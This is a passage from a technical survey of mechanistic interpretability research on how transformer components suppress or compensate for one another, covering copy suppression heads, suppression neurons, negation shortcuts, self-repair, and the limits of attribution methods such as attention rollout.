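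The 225 prompts combined 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", with 15 countries. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, attend to the country and carry its name to the last position. The MLP in layer 10 then shifts the prediction from the country to the capital.

Lv and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the capital's logit, relative to the mean logit over the vocabulary. They patched the path from each head to the final residual stream, replacing the head's output with its average over all the prompts. L10H7 and L11H10 stood out as negative, and did so again when the prompt began with one or two solved examples.

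However, when Lv and colleagues replaced the two heads' outputs with their averages, the capital's probability rose only slightly and stayed low through the last layers. The country's probability fell less in layer 10 but still fell steeply in layer 11. Lv and colleagues conclude that the heads mainly suppress the country.

Copy suppression predicts this, because the country is in the prompt and earlier layers already predict it. The smaller effect on the capital may be a by-product, because L10H7 tends to suppress words related to the one it attends to, and "Paris" is related to "France". Lv and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

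Suppressing the country also offsets part of the capital's loss in probability. Suppose the logits are 3 for "Paris", 0 for "France" and 3 for "not", and the heads contribute −0.5 to "Paris" and −2 to "France". Removing both contributions raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.49 to 0.55. If the logit of "France" stayed at 0, the probability of "Paris" would rise to 0.61.

### How the last layer lowers confidence

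In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the capital's probability falls after the attention heads and again after the MLP. Lv and colleagues found that the drop remained whichever single head they blocked, so they looked for something that many heads do together.

Most heads in this layer attend to the first token of the prompt. Researchers usually take this as a sign that a head is inactive, but from that position some of these heads still promote frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, and others promote letters and word fragments. To test whether this dilutes the prediction, Lv and colleagues masked the attention so that each head could attend only to the current position.

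Lv and colleagues fitted a regression that expresses the MLP's output as a weighted sum of the head outputs, the incoming residual stream and a constant vector b, which the MLP adds whatever the country is. In GPT-2 Small, b points in nearly the same direction as the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by how often each token occurs in the training text (the cosine similarity is 0.933, where 1 means the same direction). Adding b therefore favours common tokens, so they subtracted it from the residual stream.

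| GPT-2 Small, no solved examples | Capital's probability after the last attention layer | Capital's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.41% | 5.53% |
| Heads masked | 31.68% | 15.51% |
| Heads masked and b subtracted | 31.68% | 25.93% |

Masking the heads nearly tripled the final probability. Subtracting b then recovered about two-thirds of what the MLP had still been taking away.

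These gains show that the last layer makes the model less confident in the capital, but not that it targets the correct answer. The heads mostly add to the logits of rival tokens. The vector b is the same for every country, so it can't depend on which capital is correct. Lv and colleagues propose that the MLP pushes the residual stream away from the capital and toward the average token. Within the plane of those two directions, b matches this description well in GPT-2 Medium (0.976) and fairly well in GPT-2 Large (0.661), but they report only a relatively small similarity in GPT-2 Small, the model in the table. They call their MLP hypothesis anecdotal because they had the word frequencies needed to test it only for the GPT-2 models.

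They interpret the whole pattern as protection against overconfidence, because training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. They didn't measure calibration, so the evidence for this is weaker than for L10H7. Some of the lost confidence may be appropriate. "The capital of France is" can continue with "not", which GPT-2 Small tends to predict here. The last layer also lowers the capital's probability less when solved examples show that a city name should follow.

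The last layer's heads don't lower the capital's probability in every model. In OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, both the heads and the MLP in the last layer lower it. In Llama-2 7B, the last MLP still lowers it, but the last layer's heads raise it, and only one of the 32 heads attends mainly to the first token. The chat version of Llama-2 7B gives the capital a final probability of 76.60 percent, compared with 29.11 percent for the base version. Lv and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may weaken the last layer's effect, but they leave this for others to test.

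The regression also suggests that an earlier MLP partly cancels the output of some heads. In layer 9, the weights for 10 of the 12 heads are negative. The most negative is −0.64, for L9H11, which means the MLP's output contains that head's output multiplied by −0.64. L9H8, which carries the country's name, has a small positive weight of 0.08. Lv and colleagues infer that the MLP makes this head stand out by erasing the others. Replacing the MLP outputs with the regression's estimates barely changed the capital's average logit (13.08 compared with 13.15), so the regression describes these prompts well. Testing whether the MLP responds to each head separately would require changing one head's output and measuring how the MLP's output changes.

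### Neurons that suppress tokens

An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, plus a constant. Direct logit attribution therefore also works for single neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied it to the output vector of every neuron in five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in their random seed.

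The five models contain many suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a related group of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One lowers the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Another lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Neurons that promote such groups become more common from about the middle of the network onward, and suppression neurons become much more common at the very end. This pattern was nearly the same in all five models and also appeared in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

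Suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years is more active just before a year such as "1970". Removing it would therefore tend to raise the correct answer's logit when that answer is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several promoting and suppressing neurons together give a better estimate than any one of them. As with copy suppression, this would be useful if the model would otherwise give the suppressed tokens too much probability. Gurnee and colleagues inferred the neurons' role from weights and activations, and didn't ablate the neurons to see whether the loss rises.

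They did intervene on a neuron that reduces confidence by another route. Neuron 945 in layer 23 of one GPT-2 Medium model has a large output vector that barely changes the relative logits of any tokens. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the norm of the residual stream increased, so the final normalisation divided it by a larger number. The logits moved closer together and the entropy rose, but the correct token's rank hardly changed. They compared these effects with those of twenty randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers. Direct logit attribution with the normalisation held fixed would give this neuron a score near zero, even though removing it could raise the top token's logit.

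A neuron in layer 22 writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy. Gurnee and colleagues caution that fixing an activation doesn't show how the model normally uses the neuron. In some cases, a higher activation of the first neuron lowered the entropy.

Neurons can also weaken an attention head's output. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 does this by making L5H0 attend more to the first token, from which heads in this model usually write little. For the median head, the vector written from the first token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the neuron's contribution to the head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. The neuron therefore inhibits the head, but the neuron's effect on the answer depends on what the head writes.

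In the early layers, many neurons suppress the current token. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for token detectors in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These neurons activate almost exclusively for a few tokens, and almost every time those tokens occur. The largest model has 5,351 of them. One in layer 10 responds to forms of "school". It promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and most strongly suppresses "school" itself.

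More than 80 percent of token detectors have output vectors that would lower the logits of the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model explicitly removing information about the current word before predicting the next one. Such a neuron would lower the correct answer's logit only when the next word repeats the current one. The evidence comes from comparing output vectors with the vocabulary, which doesn't account for the many later layers that can change an early neuron's contribution.

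### When the prompt forbids the answer

In all these cases, lowering the correct answer's logit is at best useful on average, but some prompts require it. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told the chat version of Llama-2 7B to complete a factual statement truthfully in one word without using a forbidden word. For the statement "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the two instructions conflict if the forbidden word is "California" but not if it is "Florida".

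On average, forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by a factor of more than 1,000. The factor is this large partly because the researchers kept only questions where the model gave the correct answer more than 50 percent probability when it wasn't forbidden, and where forbidding it cut the odds at least a hundredfold.

The researchers divided the final residual stream into 1,057 components: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. They started from a run whose prompt forbade a wrong answer and replaced one component's output with its output from a run whose prompt forbade the correct answer. They made the replacement only in the final sum, so the outputs of later components stayed the same. They measured the change in the correct answer's log odds. If only one token's logit changes, its log odds change by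 the same amount, whatever its starting probability. Like the logit difference, this metric doesn't distinguish lowering the correct answer's logit from raising the logits of competing tokens.

The strongest single component, L18H9, reduced the odds by a factor of about 2.3. Replacing the 35 highest-ranked components together (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) was enough to reproduce the full average suppression. The 13-billion-parameter model needed 36 components, and the 70-billion-parameter model needed 34. Because these experiments insert the suppression into a run that lacks it, they don't show that removing the 35 components from a run that forbids the correct answer would bring the answer back. A few of the lowest-ranked heads raise the odds of the forbidden answer.

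Several of the important heads resemble copy suppression heads. The ten highest-ranked heads give the forbidden word 19.6 percent of their attention on average, compared with 0.86 percent for the rest, and their OV matrices tend to lower the logit of whatever they attend to. They also attend more to the forbidden word when it is the correct answer, so the model's own prediction probably helps direct their attention, as it does for L10H7. But the prediction isn't the only influence. When the researchers took L18H9's query from a prompt that forbade the correct answer and its keys from a prompt that forbade another word, the head still attended to the forbidden word.

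Other heads don't fit this description. L31H27 ranks twelfth but gives the forbidden word only 0.04 percent of its attention. L19H13 attends to the word more than L31H27 does and has a more suppressive OV matrix, but it isn't among the 35. The researchers couldn't fully explain the attention of even one suppressing head, and they describe the mechanism as a collection of messy heuristics.

One of these heuristics can make the model suppress an answer that isn't forbidden. L27H29 tends to attend to "California" even when it isn't the forbidden word. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model completed the Golden Gate Bridge statement with "California" with 96.3 percent probability. Adding "from California" to the end of "You are an obedient assistant" reduced this to 17.7 percent and made "San Francisco" the top answer. The researchers then replaced the suppressing components' outputs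 with their outputs from the ordinary prompt.

| Components restored | Probability of "California" |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Top suppressing head | 37.3% |
| Top three heads | 59.9% |
| Top three heads and top four MLP layers | 94.3% |

Here removing the suppression corrects an error, while on the original task it would make the model break the rule. The components are largely the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the sign of the removal effect whether they are following the prompt. The table covers a single prompt. The same added words also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the researchers found no version that worked on the largest model, whose heads' attention they had analysed in less detail.

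### Features that hold back a refusal

A model can also withhold an answer when it classifies the entity in the question as unfamiliar. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a circuit in a Claude model that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar entities and determines whether the model answers or says that it doesn't know. The paper studies this circuit with attribution graphs, which connect the learned features active on a prompt and give each connection a positive or negative weight.

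A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* summarises the proposed mechanism, in which the model declines to answer by default and features for a known entity, such as Michael Jordan, inhibit this default. If the account is right, removing the features behind the default refusal should make an answer more likely, so their connection to the answer is negative. Removing the known-entity features should make an answer less likely, so their effect on the answer is positive even though they work by inhibiting the refusal, as with the inhibition heads in IOI.

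The default refusal can be worth keeping. A name such as Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch it off even if the model doesn't know the fact in question, and the model may then make something up.

*Do I Know This Entity?* provides separate evidence that such features control refusal. It uses sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model knows an entity. Steering the model along these directions made it refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes of unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. This shows that the directions affect refusal, but not that they do so by inhibiting a default.

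Attribution graphs of this kind also leave out inhibition that works by changing where heads attend. They rely on transcoders, networks that reproduce an MLP layer with sparsely active features, and transcoders read and write only at a single position. Anthropic's researchers explain on their Transformer Circuits Thread that the graphs therefore omit the computations that determine attention patterns. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small work mainly through those computations, so a graph could include the name movers' output without showing what reduced their attention to John. Later work on the same site adds attributions for queries and keys.

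### Negation and shortcuts

To complete a prompt containing "not" correctly, a model has to rule out answers that the other words suggest. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six base models of around 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might be "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "dog" is right and "frog" is wrong. The other replaces "not" with "indeed", which makes "frog" right. They counted an answer as correct if the right word had a higher logit than the wrong one, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

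The models did very well without "not" and close to chance with it. Still, in 95 to 98 percent of pairs, "not" shifted the logit difference in the right direction, but often too little to change which word scored higher.

Zhou and colleagues suspected the attention heads in the later layers. To disable them, they let each token attend only to itself and the first token in every layer from a chosen one onward. This intervention is fairly mild, because on average 64 to 80 percent of the last token's attention already goes to those two positions.

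| Model | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | Accuracy with "not" after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |

The ablation raised accuracy in all six models, by 8 to 21 percentage points. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure the gain. Even with the ablation, about a third of the answers were wrong.

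Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ablated heads promote a shortcut, raising the logit of "frog" because of its association with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contains "not". In IOI, by contrast, L10H7 directly lowers the correct answer's logit. Accuracy here depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the table can't confirm whether the ablated heads raise the wrong answer's logit or lower the correct one's.

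Some of the attention in these layers helps. When Zhou and colleagues ablated the attention in a few layers of Llama-3.1 at a time, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply around layer 14, rose around layer 17, and changed little near the end. They also read the prediction directly from an intermediate layer, which skips the later MLPs as well as the later attention. At the best layer, this raised Llama-3.1's accuracy only to 53.6 percent, so the later MLPs seem to help once the shortcut heads are removed.

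The useful attention around layer 14 could process "not" by lowering the logits of words related to the negated concept, as a suppressing head would, or by building a representation of the opposite and promoting words that fit it. Zhou and colleagues projected the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 onto the vocabulary and had another language model label the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens. When the prompt contained "not gas", for example, the outputs promoted "solid". When the prompt excluded Europe, they suppressed "Europeans".

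At least one layer promoted a word that fits the negated phrase in more than 80 percent of examples, and at least one layer suppressed a word related to the concept itself in more than 30 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models do both but rely more on building the opposite of the concept than on suppressing it.

The two percentages are an uncertain guide to the relative size of the effects because they measure how often each kind of word appears, not how much it changes the answer. An example also counted if even one of ten words in any of nine layers was suitable, and far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". Features in the later MLPs agree with the main result, since the words they promoted were often relevant to the answer and the words they suppressed mostly made no sense. However, the researchers found interpretable promoting features in only 8 of about 20 examples.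 Removing the suppressing and promoting parts of the attention output separately would compare their effects more directly.

The shortcut seems to form early in training. In OLMo-2, accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first, then recovered and levelled off. The Pythia models show a similar pattern on IOI, where harmful copying appears before suppression. But "not" shifted OLMo-2's logit difference in the right direction from an early stage, so the model didn't learn the shortcut long before it began to respond to negation. Zhou and colleagues didn't trace individual heads through training.

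### Effects on other behaviour

A removal that corrects one kind of answer may damage others. Zhou and colleagues partly checked this by measuring accuracy on the prompts without "not" for every starting layer. At the best layer for negated prompts, accuracy on the other prompts was already close to normal in all six models. The attention after that layer helped only on prompts without "not", so ablating it slightly reduced accuracy on them. Both kinds of prompt use the same templates and ask for the same sort of answer, and the study did not test ordinary text.

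On ordinary text, suppression can lower or raise the loss. Removing L10H7's direct effect raises GPT-2 Small's average loss, even though it raises the correct answer's logit in IOI. Gurnee and colleagues found that increasing the activation of their entropy-raising neuron lowered the loss where the model had been overconfident and raised it where the model had been underconfident.

Lv and colleagues tested their changes to the last layer on factual recall alone. Subtracting b makes common words less likely, which helps when the correct next word is "Paris" but would probably hurt when it is "the".

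## Compensation between components, and what it does to the measured effect

The measured effect of removing a component includes how later components respond, so its size can differ from what the removed component contributed. Suppose a helper adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and a later suppressor reads this and subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Without the helper, the suppressor writes 0, so the total falls by 2 even though the helper contributed 3.

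Suppressors can also hide each other's effects. Suppose suppressor A adds −1 to the answer's logit and suppressor B adds −0.5, but B would add −1 if A hadn't already lowered the logit. Removing A changes their combined contribution from −1.5 to −1, so the measured rise is 0.5, half of what A was subtracting.

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it can overshoot. If a component adds 1 to the correct answer's logit, and removing it makes later components add 1.5 more than before, the logit rises by 0.5 and the component looks like a suppressor even though it was helping.

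### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues found self-repair when they knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 Small. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, although these heads write most strongly in favour of the correct name. The researchers repeated path patching after the knockout and found that other heads had taken over. They called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied John.

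Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found a similarly small effect: the logit difference changed by 0.28 from an original 2.57. Removing the name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If the heads contributed independently, the ratio would be 1.

The negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 account for part of the repair. McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). They defined the share of self-repair that component c explains as

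(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum covers all the components after the name movers. By this formula, a negative head that goes from −2 to −0.5 repairs as much as a backup head that goes from 0.2 to 1.7. L10H7 and L11H10 together explained 39 percent. This is a share of the net repair, since any component that does worse after the ablation makes the denominator smaller and the other shares larger.

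Negative and backup heads respond to the name movers in opposite ways:

| Type of head | While the name movers predict Mary | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to Mary and lowers her logit | Attends less to Mary and suppresses her less |
| Backup | Attends less to Mary | Attends more to Mary and copies her more |

To test this for the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input that these heads receive from the name movers, using values from sentences with three unrelated names. The heads' preference for Mary nearly vanished. Their attention to Mary minus their attention to the first John was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

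The evidence for the backup heads comes from the weights. The researchers combined each name mover's OV matrix with each later head's QK matrix and calculated, for 141 names, how copying a name would change the later head's attention to it. Copying a name made negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less.

The simplest explanation, that both types of head read the predicted name's unembedding direction, accounts for only part of the result. When McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from the signal reaching the later heads' queries, most backup heads' contributions barely changed. Adding more of the direction made the negative heads attend more to Mary but had no consistent effect on the backup heads. The earlier analysis of L10H7's attention showed that even for the negative heads, the rest of the name movers' output matters about as much as that direction.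 How much a later head compensates therefore doesn't depend only on the strength of the prediction.

### How L11H10 covers for L10H7

L11H10 comes one layer after L10H7 and also performs copy suppression. When L10H7 lowers a token's logit, it weakens the prediction that L11H10 reads. Removing L10H7 restores the prediction, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

McDougall and colleagues tested this on ordinary text by keeping L10H7's direct output to the logits but ablating its influence on later components. L11H10 then responds as if L10H7 had suppressed nothing, so the two heads together should suppress too much. The loss increased about twice as much as it did with the route from L10H7 to L11H10 intact. This one connection can therefore explain up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss.

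The intact route made little difference to the KL divergence, which surprised the researchers. The loss result still suggests that the effect of removing L10H7 alone understates how much the head suppresses, but the experiment doesn't measure the size of this understatement in IOI.

### The hydra effect

Self-repair also occurs in larger models and on other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect on the top token's logit with the total effect of replacing the layer's output with values from other prompts. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones.

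Two responses explained the difference. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the top token's logit, which they named the hydra effect. Late MLP layers that had been lowering that logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

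Dropout during training isn't necessary for self-repair, because the Chinchilla model shows self-repair and DeepMind trained it without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why total effects can't distinguish erasure from self-repair. A component writes x, which normally equals u, and a later component adds f to it. In the erasure case, f is always −x, so the output is always 0. In the self-repair case, f is 0 while x equals u, but becomes u to replace x when x is removed, so the output is always u. Removing x has no effect on the output in either case, and x has the same direct effect in both, even though x normally supplies the whole output under self-repair and none of it under erasure.

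### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of +0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The sign reverses for suppressors. Removing suppressor A in the opening example raised the logit by 0.5 instead of 1, so self-repair is −0.5.

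Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed partial self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. A rise on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a head was suppressing the answer.

Some of this repair involves no later head or MLP, only the final normalisation. If it divides the residual stream by a factor S before the ablation and S′ after it, and no other component responds, then

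change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes +0.2 of it, and removing the head reduces the factor that divides the logit from S to S′, where S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.3 and losing the head's contribution subtracts 0.204, so the logit rises by about 0.1.

Rushing and Nanda saw the correct answer's logit rise when they removed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation can respond to the removal. Zero ablation is especially likely to cause such rises because it can greatly reduce the length of the residual stream vector. Across many layers and models, the normalisation made up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

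Individual MLP neurons also compensate for heads. If a head writes x toward a token and a later neuron responds with −0.7x, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M and, for each token, looked for the neuron in the final MLP layer that repaired the most. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect that became less negative after the ablation, even though the MLP layer as a whole raised the correct token's logit. No single neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined, so the neurons that suppress a head's effect may differ between prompts.

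The importance of reduced copy suppression also depends on how many heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the prompt. It divides the repair that follows their removal into reduced copy suppression, the response of all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation. With ten retrieval heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more ablated, they supplied at least twice as much as reduced copy suppression did.

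The same paper found compensation in Pythia-410M after reducing the precision of the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits. This weakens the heads without switching them off, so compensation isn't only a reaction to the unnatural state that zero ablation creates.

### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components respond to the same signal in the same way whether or not there is an ablation. The word "backup" suggests instead that a component becomes active only when another fails.

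They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons instead of simply removing it. A strength λ of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later neuron or direction r contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a line:

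E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here own_r is the contribution when λ is 0, and γ_r measures how strongly the contribution depends on the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ_r a counterweight. For example, if own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −1.5, the component contributes −1 at normal strength, −0.25 at half strength and +0.5 at zero. In an ablation that measured only normal and zero strength, the component would appear to have changed from a suppressor into a backup, although it responded to the signal in the same way throughout.

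Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

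Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single explanation of self-repair, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was too noisy to have one. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence for the components they tested, but it doesn't yet support such a general claim. In the four larger models, they chose components whose weights write words related to truth or falsity, and they tested only one task besides IOI. Their data also don't rule out other smooth curves. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, but it could matter more for the late-layer heads that Rushing and Nanda ablated.

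The linear rule is compatible with dormant backups. If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −1, a component contributes nothing in the normal run and +1 once the signal is removed. The disagreement is over whether the component responds gradually or switches on at a threshold. Testing this requires weakening the signal by several amounts.

### Clean-up that looks like suppression

Later components also cancel output that has nothing to do with the answer. An early head may write information that only the next few layers need, and later heads may then write its negative. Direct logit attribution gives all these heads a score, because any vector can happen to point partly along a token's unembedding vector. Suppose the early head's output adds 2 to the logit of "bottom" and the later heads add −1.8. The later heads get a strongly negative score for "bottom" only because they remove the early head's output.

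*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes such a case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer. L0H2 writes a vector that stays in the residual stream until layer 2, where six heads remove most of it. Over 300 prompts, the six heads' combined output along the direction of L0H2's vector was typically about −0.9 times that vector. Subtracting L0H2's output from the values that the layer-2 heads read eliminated most of this clean-up, which shows that the six heads were responding to L0H2's output.

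The researchers then chose four prompts on which direct logit attribution would be misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". L0H2 had a substantial direct attribution score for this answer, but the score stayed the same when the researchers gave the head unrelated text, so the head can't be using the words in the prompt to produce "bottom". The same test sharply changed the scores of the four other heads they examined, which had the highest attribution on these prompts.

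On ordinary text, L0H2's attribution had a correlation of −0.716 with the part of the clean-up heads' attribution that came from reading L0H2's output. Its correlation with their full attribution was only −0.159, perhaps because these heads also do other things.

Ablating the clean-up heads doesn't distinguish them from suppressors. In the numerical example, it would raise the logit of "bottom" by 1.8 if no other component responded, just as removing a suppressor would. Changing the correct token can distinguish the two. If L0H2's vector happens to lower the new token's logit, the clean-up heads raise it, whereas a copy suppression head lowers whichever copied token the model predicts. The paper therefore recommends testing prompts with different correct answers and also using activation patching to measure indirect effects. Its evidence covers one head in one small model.

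Cancellation between layers seems to be common in newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to partly reverse the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. If the two output vectors are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one.

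They also changed the strength of one layer's output in the input to the next. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it made some layers, mostly early ones, write in the same direction as the removed output. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others.

GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so studies of GPT-2 may understate how often direct logit attribution is misleading in other models. However, Patrawala and colleagues measured directions in the residual stream rather than effects on the correct answer's logit. The pattern was also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where much of what a layer writes may not be a prediction about the next token.

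### Measuring the compensation

Comparing a component's direct and total effects shows whether later components compensate, but not how. The table includes the two opening examples and a third, in which a helper writes +3 and a backup writes 0, or +1 if the helper is gone. In the two examples with a helper, the experimenter removes the helper first, and its partner is the suppressor or the backup. In the remaining example, the experimenter removes suppressor A first, and its partner is suppressor B.

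| Change in the answer's logit | Helper and suppressor | Helper and backup | Suppressors A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the component, with its partner frozen | −3 | −3 | +1 |
| Remove the component and let its partner respond | −2 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Remove only the partner | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Remove both | −2 | −3 | +1.5 |

The helper's direct and total effects are the same whether its partner is a suppressor or a backup. Removing only the partner shows whether it is a suppressor, and removing both shows how much a backup contributes once the helper is gone. For A and B, the separate effects add up to 1, but removing both raises the logit by 1.5, so the sum misses a third of the suppression.

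In a real model, the partners are usually unknown. Gong and colleagues search for them by ablating each head outside a chosen set twice, once in the normal model and once with the set removed, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. When the set was the name movers, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score calculated from the normal model alone. When they instead chose other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking no longer identified the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

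The score measures the size of an effect and not its direction, so a head ranks highly if it becomes more important, whether it helps or hurts the answer. L10H7 should become less important when the name movers are gone, so this ranking would probably miss its part in the repair. Finding such suppressors requires looking for effects that shrink as well as effects that grow.

Researchers can measure how much each later component compensates for an ablation by first freezing all later heads, MLPs and the final normalisation at their normal values, then letting them recompute one at a time. For the helper and suppressor, the change is −3 while the suppressor is frozen and −2 after it recomputes, so the suppressor's compensation is +1. Rushing and Nanda isolated the effect of normalisation by letting it recompute while everything else stayed frozen. To check their backups, Gong and colleagues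 removed the name movers while holding the selected heads at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell sharply, which confirms that these heads had been compensating.

The order of release matters when the compensating components affect each other. After the name movers are removed, releasing L10H7 weakens its suppression of Mary, which leaves more of Mary's logit for L11H10 to suppress. L11H10 will therefore seem to repair less if the researcher releases it after L10H7 instead of before. The researcher can avoid choosing an order by releasing both heads together, which measures their combined repair.

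## Attribution scores that cannot be negative

Measuring how components compensate for each other requires scores that can be positive or negative. Many tools that draw how information moves through a transformer instead give each connection a score that can't be below zero, often shown as the thickness of a line. A connection that lowers the correct answer's logit therefore either disappears from the drawing or looks like one that raises it.

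Suppose three components contribute +4, +1 and −2 to the logit of "Mary". The table shows two ways of turning these contributions into shares of the prediction.

| Contribution to the logit | Share if negative values become zero | Share if only magnitudes count |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 80% | 57% |
| +1 | 20% | 14% |
| −2 | 0% | 29% |

Setting negative scores to zero makes the third component appear to have no effect. Using magnitudes makes it appear twice as important as the second, but doesn't show that it lowered the correct answer's logit.

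### Attention weights, rollout and flow

The simplest attribution score that cannot be negative is the attention weight. It leaves out the OV part, which determines the sign of a head's effect. In IOI, the name mover L10H0 and the negative head L10H7 both attend to Mary from the last position, so their attention maps look alike even though their effects are opposite.

Researchers were already debating in 2019 whether attention explains a model's predictions, but attention maps are still used. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) includes them in an interactive viewer, and adds a second map showing contributions because attention weights may not reflect influence properly.

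Attention rollout and attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, combine the weights of all layers. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, set out both methods on the same network, which has a node for each token position after each layer. The connection from position j to position i in the next layer has the weight

c(i,j) = ½ · (Ā(i,j) + δ(i,j))

Here Ā(i,j) is the attention from position i to position j, averaged over the layer's heads. The second term represents the residual connection and is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.

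Rollout multiplies the weights along each route from a source token to the answer position, then adds up the routes. The weights are never negative, so the scores can't be either. If one route from Mary has a weight of 0.10 and raises her logit, and another has a weight of 0.05 and lowers it, rollout gives Mary a score of 0.15. The method treats each token's representation as a weighted average of those in the layer below, which leaves no way to represent subtraction.

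Averaging attention over heads hides the sign even within one layer. Suppose L10H0 and L10H7 each give Mary 0.6 of their attention and the other ten heads in layer 10 give her none. The average is 0.1 whether both heads copy her name or one copies it and the other suppresses it.

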